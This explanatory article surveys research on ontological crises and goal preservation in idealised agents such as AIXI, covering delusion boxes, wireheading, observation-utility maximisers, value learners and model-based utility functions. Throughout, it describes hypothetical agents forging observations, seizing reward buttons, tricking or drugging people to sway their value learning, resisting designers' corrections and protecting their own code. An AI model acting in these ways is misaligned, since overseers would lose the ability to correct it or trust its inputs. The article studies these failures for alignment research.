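# Keeping an agent's goals intact when its model of the world changes

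## What does it mean for a goal to depend on a model of the world?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others. Formally, it has a model that predicts what each action would lead to, and a utility function that gives every possible outcome a number so that the agent can compare its prospects. The utility function can only be about things the agent has a description of, such as its own sensor readings or the rooms, people and atoms in its model. If the agent later finds that its model is wrong, its goal may be written in terms that no longer apply. De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Most of the work on it concerns artificial agents, many of them far too idealised to build, though de Blanc notes that humans go through such crises too.

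### Agents, models and expected utility

In the standard set-up, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment then returns an observation, or percept, which is the input the agent's sensors receive at that step. The history is the full sequence of actions and observations up to some time, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses essentially the same definitions, except that its percepts also contain a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

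An agent usually can't observe everything in its environment. A hidden state is a condition of the world that the agent must infer because it can't observe it directly. Latent variables represent these conditions in the model, and the agent infers their values from its observations. The ontology is the set of states, objects and properties that the model uses to describe the world. De Blanc works with about the simplest kind of model that has all three. It has a finite list of hidden states. At each step it takes in the agent's action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

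A small decision shows the parts at work. Suppose an agent looks after a cold store full of vaccine. The compressor either works or has failed, and the agent cannot see which. It can wait, or it can call a mechanic, who costs something but will save the vaccine either way. Its utility function is this:

| | Compressor works | Compressor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Call the mechanic | 8 | 8 |

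An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. At the start, the agent gives failure a probability of 10%. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and calling has 8, so the agent waits.

Then the thermometer reads "warm". It reads warm 90% of the time when the compressor has failed, but also 20% of the time when the compressor works, because people leave the door open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives failure a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a working compressor a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the probability of failure rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. Waiting is now worth about 6.7 and calling is still worth 8, so the agent calls.

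The goal refers to the compressor's hidden state through a latent variable in the agent's model. The thermometer does not appear in the table because its reading matters only as evidence about that state.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the usual argument from economics for representing an agent's preferences as numbers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards. He argues that, according to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it behaves as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

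### AIXI

Unlike the agent in the cold store, which began with a model that somebody gave it, AIXI begins with every computable model at once. AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats the environment as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. Before it has seen anything, it gives each program *q* a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a formal version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses.

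Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the agent in one line. At step *k* of a life that lasts *m* steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when run on a universal computer *U* with the actions *a* as input, would output exactly this sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. This sum is the sequence's plausibility. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. The alternating maxima and sums to the left represent planning. The agent picks its best action, averages over what the environment might return, picks its best next action given that return, and so on. The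 agent needs no separate mechanism for learning, because programs that contradict the history so far drop out of the last sum and only the remaining ones contribute to it.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*. They point out that it does not collect the most reward in every environment.

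AIXI cannot be run, because it is uncomputable, meaning that no program computes its actions exactly. Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that some program would produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter later found that AIXI in general is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and such ties are hard to detect. The other is that the usual definition of value for an agent with an endless future conditions on the interaction never ending. They showed that an agent is limit-computable if it accepts a result within a small margin of the best and uses a different definition of value. Cruder approximations do run on real machines, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without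 being given the rules.

AIXI's models of the world are programs, and Hutter remarks that any ontology it has is implicit in them. The LessWrong article *Ontology identification* illustrates the consequence with an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. A program that predicts a webcam's output may well contain a representation of diamonds somewhere, but there is no general rule for finding it. Because the programs need only match AIXI's inputs and outputs, AIXI as it stands can maximise only functions of its inputs, even with unlimited computing power.

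### What a utility function can be written over

A goal can be defined in terms of the agent's own rewards or observations. AIXI's goal, for example, is to maximize the sum of the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. As de Blanc observes, the set of possible observation sequences stays the same however much the agent revises its theory of what causes them. No discovery in physics can therefore make a goal about observations meaningless. But an agent that can tamper with its own sensors may satisfy such a goal without changing anything else. The literature usually illustrates this problem with a "delusion box."

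A utility function can also take whole histories as input, including the agent's actions. This lets a designer make the goal depend on what the agent did as well as what it saw, still without committing to any theory of the world. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat reward as the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rebuild AIXI with utility functions of this kind and make rewards optional. They do so partly for safety, because a pure reward maximiser would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards they gave it.

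The freedom has limits, because in some cases no best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives an agent a reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*, and nothing if it never presses. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step before pressing, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. They rule out such cases by requiring continuity, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly.

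The remaining option is to define the utility function over the states of a model, as in the cold store. This is attractive because designers mostly care about the condition of the world, and in de Blanc's view any reward signal is only a proxy for that. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which he can neither see nor hear. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy, relying on his mental model of them rather than on any current observation. But a goal defined this way depends on the model, and an agent that learns its model from experience does not have one yet when its designers write the goal. Hibbard accepts that the designers must then assume something about the environment in advance.

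A utility function over states also assigns a number to every history, but that number depends on the model. Hibbard computes it by averaging the utilities of the hidden states, weighted by their probability given the history. In the cold store, the history "warm reading, then wait" scored about 6.7. If the agent learned that the thermometer was stuck on "warm", the reading would carry no information, the probability of failure would return to 10%, and the same history would score 9. This change is not a problem, because the new score is a better estimate of the same quantity, but a problem does arise when the improved model has no variable for the compressor.

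### Two meanings of preserving values

Writers on this subject use "preserving an agent's values" in two senses. It can mean that the agent keeps ranking outcomes by its original standard, or that it keeps doing what its designers intended when they gave it that standard.

There is a good argument that capable agents will preserve their values, in the sense of keeping their original standard, without anyone making a special effort. An agent considering a change to its utility function can only evaluate the change with its current one. By that measure, a future self with other goals will usually do worse. Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which he regards as odd cases: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, one so large that deleting unused parts saves worthwhile storage, and a conflict in which visibly adopting a taste for revenge deters an opponent.

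Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem and found that an agent is safe only if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and scores the future by its current utility function. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug, which allows it to replace its utility function with the constant 1. The safe agent sees that its altered self would play worse chess, so it declines. If the agent instead scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then, the replacement is optimal, and it no longer has a reason to play well. If it does not foresee the effects of modifying itself, it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. Hibbard had proved a weaker version, in which the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The newer proof covers every optimal policy, but it assumes that the agent already knows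 what each modification would do.

None of this helps if the original standard was wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who notice a mistake in the utility function will want to correct it, and that the agent will resist. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that learns its goal from labelled examples and comes to rate very highly any outcome full of animatronic figures that mimic happy people. Further examples would lower that rating. The change would be a loss by the agent's current standard, so the agent has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns from examples. Doing so would preserve its standard but prevent its designers from getting what they intended.

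Greater intelligence does not obviously close the gap, because an agent might understand exactly what its designers meant and have no motive to act on it. Soares compares this with people who learn that evolution made sex pleasurable for reproduction but do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. The designers' meaning is also much the harder of the two to state formally, and Soares concedes that intention may not have a clean definition.

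A change of model can separate the two meanings even when the designers made no mistake that they could have noticed. In the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, every utility function takes a history as its argument, so the agent can evaluate the function whatever it comes to believe. If a function is instead defined over the states of a model, the agent may be unable to evaluate it after the model changes. *Ontology identification* describes a diamond-making agent whose utility function counts carbon atoms as basic, indivisible objects, and which then finds evidence for nuclear physics. If the agent keeps the function unchanged, it cares only about the small chance that indivisible carbon exists somewhere, and it ignores the ordinary diamonds that its designers wanted. To keep making those, it would have to redefine "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons, which means editing the utility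 function that the theorem shows an agent protecting.

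## Why not define the goal over what the agent observes?

The diamond-making agent had a problem because its utility function referred to something in its model, and then the model changed. A goal about observations avoids this problem because, as de Blanc argues, the possible observation sequences stay the same when the agent's theory changes. If the agent in the cold store only wants its thermometer to read "cold" as often as possible, it can still score any future the same way after discovering that blocks of ice, not a compressor, cool the store.

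The argument assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc considers only models that share the same lists of sensor and motor symbols, and he leaves open what should happen when someone replaces the sensors. Even this modest goal would need translating if the agent got a new thermometer that reports degrees. That seems a fairly small problem, since designers usually know when they are changing the hardware.

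A much more serious problem is that an agent whose goal is a cold thermometer reading could pack the thermometer in ice and let the vaccine spoil. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the designers want one apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only a video of the room and a signal from a person who presses a button. Both are different from there being an apricot on the plate.

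### The delusion box

AIXI, as usually defined, is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only by watching the screen. But a real agent's sensors are part of the world it acts on. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a hypothetical "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses.

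Ring and Orseau's environment consists of an inner environment and the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies some function to it, and the agent receives the result. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run at that step. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have this double effect, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

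They then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does, by weighting the computable environments with a prior ρ and looking ahead. The agents differ only in what gives them utility and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
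| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | All on one step a fixed distance ahead |

For the reward-seeker, let *P* be the probability it gives to there being a box, and let *r* be its expected reward per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to return a reward of 1, it can expect at least *P*. If it abstains, it can expect *r* in the case where the box exists and at most 1 in the case where it does not:

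$$v_{\text{use}} > P, \qquad v_{\text{abstain}} < P\,r + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-r)$$

Using the box is therefore better once *P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At *P* = 0.8, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.8, and abstaining is worth at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. The threshold is higher for an agent that already does well, about 0.91 at *r* = 0.9, but it stays below 1 for any agent that earns less than the maximum.

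The threshold is an upper limit because it applies to the case most favorable to abstaining, where the agent in a world without a box would earn the full reward by abstaining and nothing by trying to use the box. If abstaining earned only 0.5 in that world too, the agent would switch at *P* = 0.5.

The goal-seeker uses the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy its goal has length *n*, and achieving the goal without the box takes *l* steps. Forging the observations is then worth at least *P* × 2<sup>−n</sup> and doing the work is worth at most 2<sup>−l</sup>, so the agent uses the box whenever *P* > 2<sup>n−l</sup>. If *n* is 3 and *l* is 10, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

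A prediction-seeker makes mistakes while it works out which environment it is in. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning exactly what lies behind it. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce a sequence that it can predict perfectly. Like the goal-seeker, it can then no longer see the real environment, whereas the reward-seeker alters only the reward and can still see everything else.

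The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Suppose that all the environments containing a box have a combined prior weight of 0.01, and that the true one has a weight of 0.000001. If the agent feeds itself the output of its own program, every environment with a box predicts the same observations. The agent then can't rule any of them out, so the combined weight of the remaining environments stays at or above 0.01. To get closer to 0.000001, it has to look at the inner environment, which the box would hide.

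Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The result for the reward-seeker is more secure than the one for the knowledge-seeker, because the sum behind it is easy to check and seems hard to dispute for an agent that believes in the box. For the knowledge-seeker, Ring and Orseau argue only that a version which already knows its true environment will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

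They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent resists the box because its utility depends on what it has yet to find out, which it cannot supply to itself. Most goals that people would want to give a machine, such as keeping vaccine cold, do not have this property, so the conclusion is not much help with them.

The second half of the paper gives a reason to doubt that a self-deluding agent would be harmless. In this part, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to zero. With the box available, the optimal agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives. It therefore behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, and the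 rewards its designers chose no longer affect what it does. The goal-seeker's case is less clear. Since it has to blind itself to use the box, it may first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

### Moving the utility function inside the agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objects to reward maximisers more generally. He argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People do not share that goal, so very capable agents of this kind will often work against them. Because the reward comes from outside the agent, the agent has a reason to influence whatever delivers it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), if a person rewards AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI does better by taking control of the button than by working out what that person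 wants.

Dewey's alternative is the observation-utility maximiser. It has no reward channel. Its designers give it a function *U* over complete histories, and at step *k* it picks the action *a<sub>k</sub>* with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h_m} U(h_m)\,P(h_m \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here *h*<sub><k</sub> is the history so far, *h<sub>m</sub>* is a possible complete history up to the final step *m*, and *P* is the agent's probability for that history given the action.

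The formula looks much like AIXI's, but the agent now computes the score itself when it compares plans. Suppose an agent considers seizing a button that used to deliver rewards. A reward maximiser predicts that it will receive large rewards and rates the plan highly. An observation-utility maximiser applies *U* to the history in which it seizes the button. If *U* counts chess games won, seizing the button adds nothing to the plan's score. *Embedded Agency* points out that an advanced reward maximiser will work against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, which means seizing control of its own reward, and that observation-utility agents don't have this problem.

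Many of these agents would still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which computes an internal utility function from its observations, does so. Moving the function inside the agent removes the incentive to seize a reward button but leaves the incentive to forge the observations that the function takes as input.

Whether an observation-utility maximiser forges its observations depends entirely on *U*, and Dewey proves that a suitable *U* can produce any behaviour. Take any agent *A*, which responds to each history with some action. Let *U* equal 1 for a history in which every action is the one *A* would have taken at that point, and 0 for every other history. An agent that maximises *U* must copy *A* at each step, because a single deviation fixes its score at 0. Observation-utility maximisers as a class therefore have no characteristic behaviour. They include AIXI, since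 the sum of its rewards is a function of its history, and also an agent that makes diamonds as its designers hoped.

So a suitable utility function over histories exists for any behaviour a designer could want from an agent. But the function in the proof contains *A* as a component, so a designer who wanted to write it for a good diamond-maker would first need a complete program for a good diamond-maker, which would make the function unnecessary.

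A designer without such a program has to start from something simpler. Suppose the agent has a webcam and *U* counts the frames that show diamonds. *Ontology identification* describes how AIXI, given a goal like this, would build a second agent that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Because histories include actions, the designer could change *U* to penalise this. But the history records actions only as motor signals, and a huge number of long signal sequences would end with something holding a picture in front of the lens. The designer would have to recognise them all, while the agent searched for any that the penalty missed. The designer wants to count a frame only if a diamond caused it, but judging that from a history requires a model of where the webcam's frames come from.

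### Learning the utility function

Dewey does not expect designers to write *U* by hand. His main proposal is the value learner, an agent that starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence. It ranks actions by

$$\sum_{h_m} P_1(h_m \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{U} U(h_m)\,P_2(U \mid h_m)$$

*P*<sub>1</sub> predicts histories, as before. *P*<sub>2</sub> gives the probability that each candidate *U* is the right one, given the history. The designers have to supply *P*<sub>2</sub>, so they must decide what counts as evidence about the right utility function.

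*Value learners and wireheading* points out that this agent has no stored value to tamper with in the usual way. *P*<sub>2</sub> is a mathematical rule that fixes in advance which actions and observations can change the agent's view of its goal. The problem is that *P*<sub>2</sub> depends on the whole history, including the part the agent has yet to bring about.

Suppose an agent can make either 10 diamonds or 100 glass beads, and that one of its two candidate functions counts diamonds and the other counts beads. It can ask a person which of them matters. If it asks plainly, the person has a 90% chance of saying "diamonds", so asking and obeying has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If it tricks the person into saying "beads", and *P*<sub>2</sub> accepts the answer however the agent obtained it, the expected value is 100. A better *P*<sub>2</sub> would give no weight to answers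 obtained by trickery, but then the designers would have to define trickery in terms of actions and observations.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Embedded Agency* describes a worse case, in which the agent gives people a drug to make its job easier. It concludes more generally that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked".

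Dewey left both probability functions unspecified. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts his proposal among those that are "speculative or vague", and proposes a specific scheme in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent in this scheme optimises the state of the environment, whereas the utility functions in Dewey's formula take histories as input. I think value learning frees designers from having to know the right utility function, but they still need a reliable account of the evidence for it, and an agent has reasons to interfere with that evidence too.

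### AIXI with a general utility function

Researchers have also tried to give AIXI itself a goal other than reward. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, describes another writer's early attempt, which assigns one utility to the entire sequence of actions and observations instead of summing rewards. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on value under ignorance, give what seems to be the first rigorous treatment of utility functions of this kind as a general class. They run into a difficulty that was hidden when the goal was reward.

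Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce observations for a while and then run forever without producing another. Nobody can remove these in advance, because no algorithm can determine which programs will keep going. As a result, the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the next observation may add up to less than 1. It might give "warm" 0.3 and "cold" 0.5, with 0.2 missing. Mathematicians call such a defective probability distribution a semimeasure. If ν(*x*) is the probability that the sequence begins with *x*, the missing amount after *x* is

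$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

where *xa* is *x* followed by one more symbol *a*.

AIXI's usual definition of value handles the missing probability by adding no further reward. But a utility function over complete histories isn't defined for a history that ends early, so the designer has to decide what the missing probability means.

One reading treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also reads it this way, with the world possibly ending and the agent with it. The utility function must then give a value to every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis yields no prediction and the agent does not know what comes next. They then consider every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations,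 and score a policy by its result under the worst distribution. They compute this score with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up.

They illustrate the death reading with a "perilous" environment. The agent can choose action 1, which pays a reward of 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but ends the interaction half of the time. The reward at step *t* counts for 2<sup>−t</sup> of its face value. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which comes to 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has only a 2<sup>−t</sup> chance of collecting its reward at step *t*, so its value is

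$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

On the death reading, then, the agent should play safe.

On the ignorance reading, it should not. Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic value of always choosing action 2 is higher than 2/3, because a reward of 0 is not possible in this environment. The value is 4/3. Even in the worst continuation, the agent receives 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at each step where the interaction continues, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. Since 4/3 is more than 1, the agent now prefers the dangerous action.

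The two readings agree when rewards can be 0 but never negative, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. If rewards can be negative, death may be worth more than continuing, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour that results.

It isn't settled which reading is right. Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, doubts that anyone has adequately justified the death interpretation. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, since under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below, while the death reading can lose this property when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. They mention another option, from Ray Solomonoff, which is roughly to ignore the hypotheses that make no prediction and rescale the others.

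This qualifies de Blanc's argument. A goal defined over observations still applies when the agent adopts a new theory of physics, but it may depend on how the agent interprets the end of its observations. In the perilous environment, the best action depends entirely on that interpretation.

The extension also does not solve the problem of external states. Its utility functions take a history as input, so they must give the same score to a world full of diamonds and a world full of perfect fakes if the agent's history is identical in both. This does not restrict what the agent can do, since it could not act differently in two worlds it cannot tell apart. The difficulty is for the designer, who must write a function that scores each history by the number of diamonds it makes likely. That requires an estimate of the diamonds behind the observations, which AIXI's programs do not readily supply.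 Wyeth does not think a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down, and says the paper does not address that problem directly. Hibbard proposes computing the score from the agent's learned model of the environment.

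## Can the goal be defined over the states the agent infers?

Hibbard's agent scores a history by finding the model that best explains it, using that model to infer what has probably been happening out of sight, and averaging a utility function over those possibilities.

In the first step, AIXI would keep every program that fits the history. Hibbard's agent keeps only one, but the program may contain chance events:

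$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h\mid q')\,2^{-|q'|}$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*′) is the probability that program *q*′ would produce the observations in history *h*, given the actions in it. The second factor is AIXI's weighting by program length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A longer program can still score highest if it gives the history a high enough probability to make up for its length.

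As *q* runs, it passes through internal states that the agent never observes. The second and third steps fit in one formula:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each *z* is one possible sequence of internal states, and *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) is the probability that *q* went through that sequence, given that it produced *h*. The function *u<sub>q</sub>*(*h*, *z*) gives the utility of the visible and hidden events together, and *u*(*h*) is the resulting score. The agent then plans as before.

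### Cleaning a room

Suppose a room is clean with probability 0.5 and a sensor reports its condition correctly 90% of the time. The agent has time for one action. It can clean the room, which works with probability 0.8 if it is dirty, or force the sensor to read "clean".

Cleaning raises the probability of a clean room to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The sensor will then read "clean" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that cares about the reading gets 0.82 from cleaning and 1 from tampering, so it tampers.

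An agent that cares about the room considers what it would infer from each reading. After cleaning, a "clean" reading would make it 98.8% sure that the room is clean (0.81 / 0.82), and a "dirty" reading would leave it 50% sure (0.09 / 0.18). The average probability that the room is clean, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 90%. A forced reading would appear whether or not the room was clean, so it carries no information and the probability stays at 50%.

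| | Clean the room | Force the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the reading | 0.82 | 1 |
| Utility of the inferred state | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Tampering is the worse choice here because it uses up the agent's only action. If the agent could clean first and then tamper without giving anything up, it would be indifferent to tampering. The agent has a reason to protect the sensor only if a reading could improve a later decision.

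Suppose cleaning carries a penalty of 0.2 and the agent can read the sensor before deciding. Without a reliable reading, its best option is to clean, which is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With a reliable reading, it can skip cleaning when the sensor reads "clean", which is worth 0.9. It can clean when the sensor reads "dirty", which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.62. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 0.76, and a working sensor is worth 0.76 − 0.7 = 0.06 to the agent.

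### Hibbard's two examples

Hibbard relies on this effect. His agents do better when they can estimate hidden states accurately, so they have a reason to keep observing. He demonstrates this in two small invented environments, each with a simple version of the delusion box.

In the first, three hidden on/off variables repeat a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of the variables, and its goal is to set a switch of its own to match the third. It can also dictate its own observations. Two on/off observations have only four combinations, too few to explain a cycle of seven. If the agent forges its observations for a few steps and then stops, it usually finds that the cycle has continued in the meantime. The agent can therefore infer that variables exist behind what it sees. Hibbard searched 1,458 simple candidates by computer, and only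 the true rules reproduced the cycle.

With this model, the agent predicts that it would lose track of the third variable if it used the box to forge its observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives its accuracy in tracking that variable as 99% of steps if it keeps watching and 50% if it uses the box, so the agent doesn't use the box.

In the second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent observes but has to predict one step ahead. The variable takes a new random value every four steps, so the agent can be right three times out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always uses the box, it can only guess and averages 0.5.

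The second example depends heavily on how the agent interprets its goal. Hibbard's specification refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to the variable behind its observation. If the agent matched the phrase to the observation itself, it could make every observation agree with its last guess and score 1, so it would use the box.

Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. Both examples are also favorable because the agent's goal is to match a variable, which directly rewards accurate knowledge. An agent whose goal is a clean room benefits from knowledge only when it changes what the agent does. Hibbard adds that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. He does not expect this to matter in practice because he thinks the real universe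 is irreducibly random.

### When the model leaves out the tampering

The agent in the room avoids tampering because its model includes the effect of tampering on the sensor. Suppose its model instead treats the sensor as 90% reliable whatever the agent does. If the agent happens to press a button that forces a "clean" reading, it will take that reading as ordinary evidence and raise its probability that the room is clean from 50% to 90%. Three forced readings would raise it to 99.9%. The agent would then see little point in cleaning, although the room is no cleaner than before.

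This agent fools itself by accident, since its model gives it no reason to press the button. A different mistake would make it tamper on purpose. Suppose it notices that the reading is always "clean" after it presses the button, and the shortest explanation it can find is that the button cleans the room. According to this model, pressing the button is worth 1 and ordinary cleaning is worth 0.9, so the agent presses the button.

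More evidence would eventually correct the mistake, because the false model predicts that 10% of the readings will be "dirty" and none are. But each reading favors the true model by a factor of only 1/0.9. If the true model is 20 bits longer, the false one remains more probable for the first 131 readings. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model, so it gives the true one no weight until then. It could discover the mistake sooner by releasing the button and seeing whether "dirty" readings return, much as the agent in the first example did.

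Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his approach needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, he writes, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The reply is fair but understates the difficulty, because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick actions that its model overrates. If the model is wrong about the agent's own sensors, acting on that error can also remove the evidence that would have exposed it.

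### What the designers must supply

The designers write the goal before the agent has a model, so Hibbard proposes that they write specifications, which an algorithm later matches to structures in the model. A specification could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In one of his examples, the utility function equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, and a name, an address and pictures might identify him.

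These specifications are the advance assumptions that Hibbard concedes, and they can turn out to be false. In his first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". It would match nothing if the agent observed every variable, and it would be ambiguous if two were unobserved. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps exploring to find one. Hibbard assumes a suitable matching algorithm exists but does not describe one.

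A wrong match could be worse than no match, because the agent would keep acting without noticing the error. For example, pictures of John Smith might match the part of the model that represents photographs of him rather than the man himself, and the agent would then try to produce photographs of a healthy man.

Hibbard says that the approach is impossible if the designers know nothing about the environment, but that other approaches have trouble in that case too. Even using a reward signal requires assuming that rewards from the environment accurately reflect what the agent should be doing. This seems right, though designers who rely on rewards only have to make assumptions about one signal, while Hibbard's designers have to anticipate the contents of a model that nobody has seen.

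### Keeping the function without keeping its meaning

In Hibbard's proof that an agent would keep its utility function, a policy chooses both the next action and the policy that will take over afterwards, and the agent judges every option by its current utility function.

Switching to a new policy can't be strictly better than keeping the present one. If it were, the new policy would have to do better after at least one next observation. But after that observation, the present policy would choose the best available combination of action and successor, including anything the new policy would have chosen, so it can't do worse.

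The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it has enough computing power to work out these values, and that the environment can't read or rewrite the agent's program. The result depends heavily on the rule that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, because this settles every tie in favor of staying the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result therefore shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The result holds even for agents that ignore the effects of self-modification.

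Their stronger theorem does not cover tampering with inputs. They note that their chess agent might keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program to report wins. Defining utility over the state of the game is supposed to remove the motive for that, so an agent needs both kinds of protection.

The proof treats the utility function as a fixed function of the history, but Hibbard's function contains the model *q*, which changes as the agent learns. His 2015 book makes the dependence explicit:

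$$u(h)=\mathrm{proc}\big(\lambda(h_m)\big)(h)$$

Here *h<sub>m</sub>* is the history up to the time *m* when the agent learned its model, and λ(*h<sub>m</sub>*) is that model. The designers' procedure, proc, matches their specifications to the model and returns a utility function. When the agent learns a new model, the same proc can return a different utility function. For example, "clean" might match "free of visible dust" at first and "free of bacteria" after the agent learns some microbiology. The new utility function would then rank disinfecting above vacuuming.

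The designers might welcome this change. Hibbard wants the agent to update its utility function because any early version only approximates what the designers meant. But he recognises that the agent might remove these updates from its own definition, just as Soares's agent would remove the part of itself that learns from examples.

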